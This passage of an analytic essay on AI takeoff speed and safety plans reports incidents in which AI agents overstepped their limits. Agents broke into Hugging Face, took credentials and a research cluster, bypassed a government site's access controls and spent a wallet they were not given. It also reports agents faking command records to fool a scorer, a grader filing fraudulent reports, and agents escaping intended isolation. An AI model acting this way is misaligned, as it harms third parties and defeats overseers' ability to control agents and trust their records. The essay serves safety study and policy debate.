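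The agents had little reason to do this, even given their own goals. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task without doing the task. But they believed the automated scorer would also check how they got the answer, so they looked for ways to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how they got their answers, so they could have passed without trying to fool it or attacking Hugging Face.

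The agents worked together surprisingly well. They divided up the work, and one handed out about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Some recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside what OpenAI had asked for, but went ahead with it.

They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined, an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. All the examples METR found were small tests. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". They were trying to fool the scorer. But the investigators were reading the same transcripts, so a technique meant for the scorer could have misled them too.

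The agents took a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and credentials for several of its internal systems. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the attack didn't affect its products or customer data.

OpenAI was slow to notice what the agents were doing. One of its teams had seen agents leaving each other messages in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't understand how much the agents were communicating. The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm three days later.

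Both investigations depended heavily on AI. METR used about $400,000 worth of AI services and left much of the analysis to what it calls "often-unreliable AI agents", because there was far too much for people to read. OpenAI used AI monitors to review its models' reasoning during training, and found that complicated cheating had become more common over one training run and that training had then reinforced it. OpenAI had adjusted these monitors to look for the kinds of behaviour it now knew about, so it isn't clear that they would have flagged a problem in May. Even so, the warning signs existed before the attack, and an AI auditor could have found them.

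### Other agents that went too far

In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would disclose cases like this and came with the first six reports. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most of the incidents happened in May or June, but OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later.

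In one case, an agent got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it and used the money in it to finish the task. The model's written reasoning covered whether it had permission and concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

In the hospital case, the AI grader marked some of the agent's answers as correct and didn't consistently object to how the agent had got them. Bengio thinks rewards for successful cheating may also help explain the Hugging Face attack, since a scoring program that fails to detect cheating will reward it. In October, another AI grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found. Developers use AI graders because there is too much work for people to mark, so a bad grader can reinforce bad behavior many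 times before anyone checks.

Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that in June an OpenAI agent got into a statistics website run by Australia's public health insurance system and opened files that weren't public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government didn't think at that stage that the agent had reached anyone's personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

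Agents from other companies misbehave too. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, lists 44 cases in which an agent acted against its users' intentions, and 25 of them involved both overstepping and deception. Of the cases that came from public documents, 21 were in Anthropic's reports on its own models and three were in an OpenAI post. A company that publishes more will appear more often, so this difference doesn't show that Anthropic's agents are worse. OpenAI's 19 cases are likewise only the ones it found and decided to publish, so none of these counts measures how often agents misbehave.

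### What a stronger swarm might do

Amodei says that other companies, including Anthropic, have had similar but less severe incidents. He warns that a more capable swarm with the same faults could cause a catastrophe. He fears a botnet that might do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage.

The argument depends on the faults staying the same. OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and it now monitors all of its reinforcement learning and evaluation for misalignment. It has also improved how it grades alignment. If these changes work, the next swarm should have fewer faults, less opportunity to act on them, or both.

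A stronger swarm might also have different goals. The agents in July were trying to pass a test, and there is no sign that they were planning to gain power over people. But some of them started collecting passwords and access because these might be useful to the group later, whether or not the agents needed them for their own tasks. An AI with an ordinary goal can end up seeking power in this way, and it would be much harder to stop in agents that could hide it.

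The danger level depends on a developer's defences, and the attack showed that OpenAI's were weaker than it believed. Its agents could talk to one another when it thought they were isolated, and they reached the internet when it thought they couldn't. If OpenAI had estimated in June how capable a model would have to be to escape its control, the estimate would probably have been too high. Anyone reassured by a wide gap between the frontier and the danger level would have been relying partly on defences that didn't exist.

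### Inside the window, or only harmful

All this can be read as good news about the window. Nothing these agents did came close to overpowering humanity. OpenAI was able to stop the test runs, lock down the main model's weights and investigate. Meanwhile, AIs were finding ways to reduce deception in other models and reading transcripts that people would never have had time to read. On this reading, AI is already useful for this kind of work and still below the danger level, which is where Carlsmith wants to spend as much time as possible.

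A sceptic could conclude from the same year's evidence that AIs already do harm but can't do the research that matters most. The AIs succeeded on problems that researchers had chosen because they were easy to score. Many of their methods refined published ones, and the agents cheated even under close supervision. Anthropic itself says that the April results are "certainly not a sign" that frontier models are general-purpose alignment scientists.

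These readings are compatible because they use different standards for both help and danger. Under the first, AI only has to do some valuable safety work before it is able to take over, and the evidence from 2026 strongly suggests that it can. The second requires AI to work out how to make a superintelligence safe, and nothing from 2026 shows that it can. If a plan needs better monitoring and more experiments, there is good reason to think that AI is now strong enough to help and still too weak to take over. But AI is not yet strong enough for plans that need new ideas about alignment that no experiment can test, and it has already done some harm before reaching that level.

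It is still unclear whether the first kind of work leads to the second. Sonnet 5's success with Opus 4.8 suggests that an AI can help align a more capable one when people can measure the result. The attempt to apply a method from two small models to Sonnet 4 suggests that this help may not extend to problems much different from the original one. A good next test would be to have agents develop a way of training AIs to judge research, then check how often the trained AIs correctly judge work whose quality people know but the agents don't.

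Developers will also find it hard to remove the harmful behaviour and keep the helpful behaviour. Wen and colleagues gave their agents a forum for sharing ideas, and OpenAI's agents built their own. In both cases, agents that shared what they had learned could do more than agents working alone, and they were very persistent in finding ways around obstacles. Alder could stop its agents from communicating with each other and make them give up sooner, but they would then be worse researchers.

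## How each assumption changes which plans can work

Companies and governments have to choose a plan before anyone knows whether the next few AI models will be a little or much stronger than today's, or how well developers will be able to hold back dangerous abilities. The table compares five plans in four situations. Developers can separate dangerous abilities from useful ones only in the fourth situation, where progress is also continuous.

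| Plan | Continuous and slow | Continuous and fast | Jump past the danger level | Separable abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn from failures of weaker systems | Works only if the lessons still hold once an AI could take over | Same condition, with little time to apply the lessons | Fails | Better: people can study very able AIs that can't take over |
| Hand safety research to AIs | Best chance, with time to check the work | Possible if safety work speeds up enough and people can check it | Fails unless the new AI happens to be trustworthy | Works for research that doesn't need the dangerous abilities |
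| Stop at a chosen level | Works if rivals stop too | Works only with small steps and quick tests | Fails: the stop comes one model too late | Works, with more useful AI at the stopping point |
| Stop well before the danger level | Works, but gives up years of AI help | Works, but a broken agreement leaves little time to react | Works if the margin is bigger than the jump | Works, but gives up help that was safe to use |
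| Build only limited systems | Safe, but the limits also block most research | Same, and rivals' general AIs soon overtake | A jump in general ability may bring back the missing one | Works while everyone keeps to the limits |

"Fails" means that people following the plan would have no good reason to expect success. They might still be lucky, for example if an AI that jumped past the danger level turned out to have good goals.

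### Why slow progress may not be enough

Learning from weaker systems looks safest when progress is slow, because people have time to understand each failure before they build the next model. But slow progress doesn't remove the problem of the first critical try. Suppose Alder trains twenty models, each slightly stronger than the last, and only the twentieth has a good enough chance of success to attempt a takeover. Slower progress gives Alder more tests, but only on models that had no reason to attack because they were too unlikely to succeed.

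Whether a stronger model will behave as well as earlier ones depends largely on why the earlier ones behaved well. If training gave them good habits, a slightly stronger model will probably have the same habits. If they behaved well because they expected to fail, their record is weak evidence of how a model that expects to succeed will behave. Some lessons from earlier models are useful in either case. For example, OpenAI learned in July that agents it thought it had isolated could reach the internet, and fixing that makes escape harder for the next model whatever its goals are.

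Stopping at a chosen level gets harder as progress speeds up, even without jumps. At twelve times its usual pace, Alder would have a new model about every three weeks instead of every nine months, probably before anyone had finished testing the last one.

A jump also harms the plan of handing safety research to AIs, though less obviously, because Greenblatt would hand the work to an AI that is already past the danger level. Before the handover, he wants weaker AIs to help align that AI, and he wants people to have good evidence that it is trustworthy. If the danger level is 70 and Alder-2 comes out at 75 instead of 60, Alder has only Alder-1 to help, and Alder-1 is too weak to be much use.

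Limited systems work best if an AI can have some abilities without others, but Carlsmith regards both "tool AI" and a global pause as stages on the way to a fuller solution. A permanent limit would need permanent enforcement, which would be hard to maintain and perhaps dangerous in itself. People would also lose any benefits that only a superintelligence could provide.

### Which safety work is worth doing

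Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued in 2022 that takeoff speed should also change what safety researchers work on. If takeoff is fast, the risk of AI takeover never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022, so the people who already worry about it will do most of the alignment research. They should pick a technical problem and try to solve it. If takeoff is slow, many of the same problems will appear first in ordinary products, and companies will assign far more people to them. Researchers worried about takeover should then predict what those people will neglect and work on that.

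His example was using AIs to help judge other AIs' answers. He had thought safety researchers needed to develop this proposal, but came to think that companies would obviously do a simple version anyway, though perhaps not push it as far as it could go. He was right about the simple version, since AI graders and monitors are now routine.

One commenter doubted that slow takeoff would make the danger more obvious, because companies fix the problems that customers notice and may train their systems in ways that hide the others. For example, a social network changes when users complain about too much clickbait, but users may think a feed is fine when it shows them only opinions they share. Shlegeris replied that people would notice slightly misaligned AI if they used it every day, and that small catastrophes would make the risk clearer.

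The events of 2026 partly support both. The attack on Hugging Face helped persuade Amodei that AI development had to slow down. But customers would never have noticed that Mythos Preview often recognised tests without saying so.

Another commenter pointed out that a takeoff lasting *N* years is still too short if the safety research takes *N* + 1 years. Some of the work can't go much faster with more people, and scientific ideas can take decades to win general acceptance. This is a reason to start the slowest work early, however fast takeoff turns out to be.

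### The argument for building AI sooner

While Shlegeris asked how people should respond to takeoff speed, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in 2023 that they might be able to affect it. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought it would be safest for powerful AI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. He expected an early arrival to make a slow takeoff more likely, partly because there would be less of a "compute overhang", which is computing power that developers could put into AI but haven't yet.

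*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a post by two outsiders who weren't fully convinced, tried to give the strongest version of the argument:

1. A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast, discontinuous one. Society has time to respond, and developers can use each model to help align the next.
2. It is more likely if AI comes soon. In 2023 there were only a few leading companies, all of them Western and most of them worried about the risks, so they could coordinate more easily. There was also less unused computing power that somebody could suddenly put to use.
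3. Time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, because researchers can experiment on very powerful systems and governments can respond to real ones.
4. People can get through such a takeoff safely, by slowing down when tests reveal a danger and by using AI to help with alignment.

The post says a late, slow takeoff would be even safer but is less likely. A developer might therefore give up some time before takeoff to gain time during it.

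One commenter guessed that a six-month pause would shorten takeoff by about three months, because chips would keep improving while work on algorithms stopped. At that rate, a pause is worthwhile if a month during takeoff is worth less than two months before it. Another commenter thought that time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research as time before it, in which case the same pause would not be worthwhile.

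The trade works only if moving faster early makes takeoff slower. A third commenter objected that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, and imagined two equally likely worlds. In the first, alignment is hard and takeoff is fast whatever companies do, so accelerating cuts the chance of survival from 1% to 0%. In the second, unused computing power matters a lot, and accelerating raises the chance from 5% to 50%. The average chance of survival is 25% with accelerating and 3% without. The commenter therefore favoured accelerating, but nearly all of the advantage comes from the guess of 50%.

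*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* argues that time before takeoff is also useful because it lets existing AI spread through the economy, where it could improve government decisions and leave the world better prepared. This spread could help more people make biological weapons, although the article suggests that the benefits would probably be greater.

### Whether a delay stores up computing power

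AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions under which limiting the computing power used for training would cause faster progress later. First, the limit has to end suddenly or developers have to evade it. Second, progress has to be able to return to roughly where it would otherwise have been.

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, written in 2023, gives reasons to doubt the second condition. If a pause kept companies from training larger models, they would buy fewer chips, chipmakers would build fewer factories, and fewer people would go into AI. Developers would have to make up for this lost growth after the pause, and some of it would take nearly as long as it would have without one. The pause would do harm only if they caught up faster than AI would have advanced during a normal takeoff. The article argues that this is unlikely because even a "slow" takeoff would probably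 last only a couple of years.

A commenter replied with figures for a three-year pause. Three generations of chips, each four times as good as the last, would give developers 64 times as much computing power for the same money. Better algorithms might contribute another factor of 64, and spending that doubled every year would add a factor of 8. Together these would make the first training run after the pause effectively about 32,000 times as large. The figure for algorithms looks too high. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, three years gives a factor of about 23, which would still bring the total to more than 11,000.

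The strength of this argument therefore depends on what the pause covers. Another commenter expected governments to restrict only the largest training runs, so most research and chip production would continue. Developers could then almost fully catch up after the pause, as Lifland expects after Anthropic's six-week training delay. The argument is much weaker against a pause that also limits chips and research.

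Historical evidence is limited. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* (2023) looked for technologies that advanced suddenly after a pause because their inputs had kept improving, and found none.

Nobody has paused frontier AI since 2023 for long enough to test the premise directly. But the evidence so far goes against the hope that an early start would leave less computing power for a fast takeoff. By the estimates Lermen cites, AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months, or grows roughly 35-fold every three years. Early success probably attracted much of the money for this growth. METR also attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to work done by AI, which the argument about unused computing power didn't cover. Chinese companies are also now close behind American ones, which makes coordination harder than it was in 2023. Altman could still be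 right that a later takeoff would have been even faster.

The build-up may not continue at this rate. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI expects investors to increase spending in smaller steps and check their returns before each one. Larger projects also take longer to finish. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, cite an estimate that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. They blame this gap for the fall in AI shares before the November elections. If investors pull back when they expect too little revenue, they would probably also build less during a pause, as the 2023 article argued. People would still need chips to run existing models, however.

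Plan A would deliberately keep building AI computing power. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that the world's total would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes a takeoff driven by better software about five times as fast. By that estimate, if the agreement broke down in 2033, takeoff would be 25 times as fast, so one that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. If the agreement broke down in 2040, takeoff would be about 600 times as fast and take less than a day.

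How much harm the extra computing power does depends on how dangerous AI would be without Plan A. If a takeoff already had a 99% chance of killing everyone, making it faster could add little risk. But if the risk was only 10%, and a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented a very fast takeoff, the extra computing power could create the danger that Plan A is meant to avoid.

Forethought leans towards doing the reverse at first, by freezing the construction of chips and data centres and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if this went badly, but they would struggle to persuade anyone to destroy existing data centres. One serious drawback is that better software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. Another is that software improvements may produce models that reason in a form people can't read, while larger models could keep reasoning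 in words.

### Greenblatt's five plans

The political will available determines how much time people can add to the window. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, orders five plans by how much of it they need. (His Plan A resembles the AI Futures Project's Plan A but is a broader category.)

| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work | What it assumes about the window |
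|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years | People can stretch it by controlling the pace of AI everywhere |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | An American lead can stretch it by long enough |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months | A few months is enough, and the company still leads when AI reaches the useful level |
| D | A small team inside a company | Whatever the race allows | It is long enough without any delay |
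| E | Almost nobody | None set aside | Nothing, since hardly anyone would use it |

Greenblatt estimates a 7% risk of AI takeover under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, but they imply that political will could reduce the risk more than tenfold. After weighing how likely each situation is as well as how risky, he still recommends working mainly on Plans C and D. This puts a lot of responsibility on the leaders and staff of AI companies.

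Plan D shows that a window may not help much when the people using it have few resources. If 20% of a company's resources can provide the work of 10,000 experts, as in Greenblatt's earlier example, a team with 1% would get the work of 500. The team also couldn't stop the company from training the next model.

Greenblatt later helped draft a roadmap for Plan C. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes the roadmap's two important capability levels. At the first, AIs could take over safety research if they were also aligned. The second is the highest level at which people can still control AIs well enough to get useful work from them. The company would normally stop at the first level, spend most of its lead making the AIs trustworthy, and then hand safety research over to them. It would save some of the lead because the AIs would also need time to work safely.

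If control still works at the handover level, the company can do all of this inside the window. But suppose Alder can control its models up to 70 and needs one at 75 to take over the research. It can stop at 70, where its AIs aren't good enough, or go on to 75, where it may not be able to control them. The roadmap generally favors accepting some of that danger to have more time to prepare the handover, but stopping earlier if the company has a large lead. If Chinese progress depended mostly on stolen American work, American companies might instead go only as fast as China does.

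The roadmap also considers letting rivals overtake. The company would stop making its AI more capable, put all its effort into safety research and give the results to whoever was ahead. Its rivals might not use them, and company leaders would probably reject the plan anyway. Copying human brains in software might let people do the research at AI speeds, but Plan C allows only months, and Greenblatt guesses, with very low confidence, that this would take three to five years even with powerful AIs and enormous funding. The roadmap calls a takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome" of Plan C, and says companies will probably do something less sensible in practice.

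### The cost of being wrong about continuity

Someone who expects smooth progress can still leave room for a jump. Suppose Alder's tests are perfect, but any new model might be up to 15 points stronger than Alder planned. If the danger level is 70 and each planned step is 20 points, Alder can safely train another model only if the current one scores 35 or less. Alder-1 scores 40, so Alder has to stop there, 10 points below the useful level.

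If Alder takes steps of 5 points, it can continue as long as its current model scores 50 or less. It trains models at 45, 50 and 55, then stops with a useful one. If the last model had come out 15 points stronger than planned, it would have scored 70, which is still not past the danger level. In general, a developer can be sure of reaching the window safely only if the window is at least as wide as one planned step plus the largest possible surprise. Alder's window is 20 points wide, so small steps protect it from a surprise of 15 points but not from one of 30.

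The only plan that works against a jump that large is to stop well before the danger level. If people rely on smooth progress and a jump comes, they may permanently lose control, whereas if they stop early and no jump was coming, they lose years of help from better AIs and delay the benefits of a safe superintelligence. A long stop could also fail politically. Carlsmith worries most that enforcing one internationally would concentrate too much power in one project or country. He also thinks democracies might lose their lead to authoritarian states.

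One disadvantage of stopping early has become smaller, because today's safe AI applications could give researchers far more help during a stop than the AIs of 2023 could have. The treaty drafted at MIRI by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would preserve access to these applications.

Governments can also prepare to halt frontier AI development without deciding when. In Barnett and Scher's "Off Switch and Halt" proposal, governments would first build the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI everywhere, then halt frontier development later. According to *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, this depends on fewer conditions than the other strategies Barnett and Scher consider. Carlsmith similarly supports "building the brakes", so that people can stop if they get stronger evidence of danger.

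An off switch would help with most of the plans in the first table. If progress is smooth, governments can let AIs do safety work and use the switch when test results begin to look worrying. If progress jumps, though, the first AI with worrying results might already be able to stop governments from using the switch.
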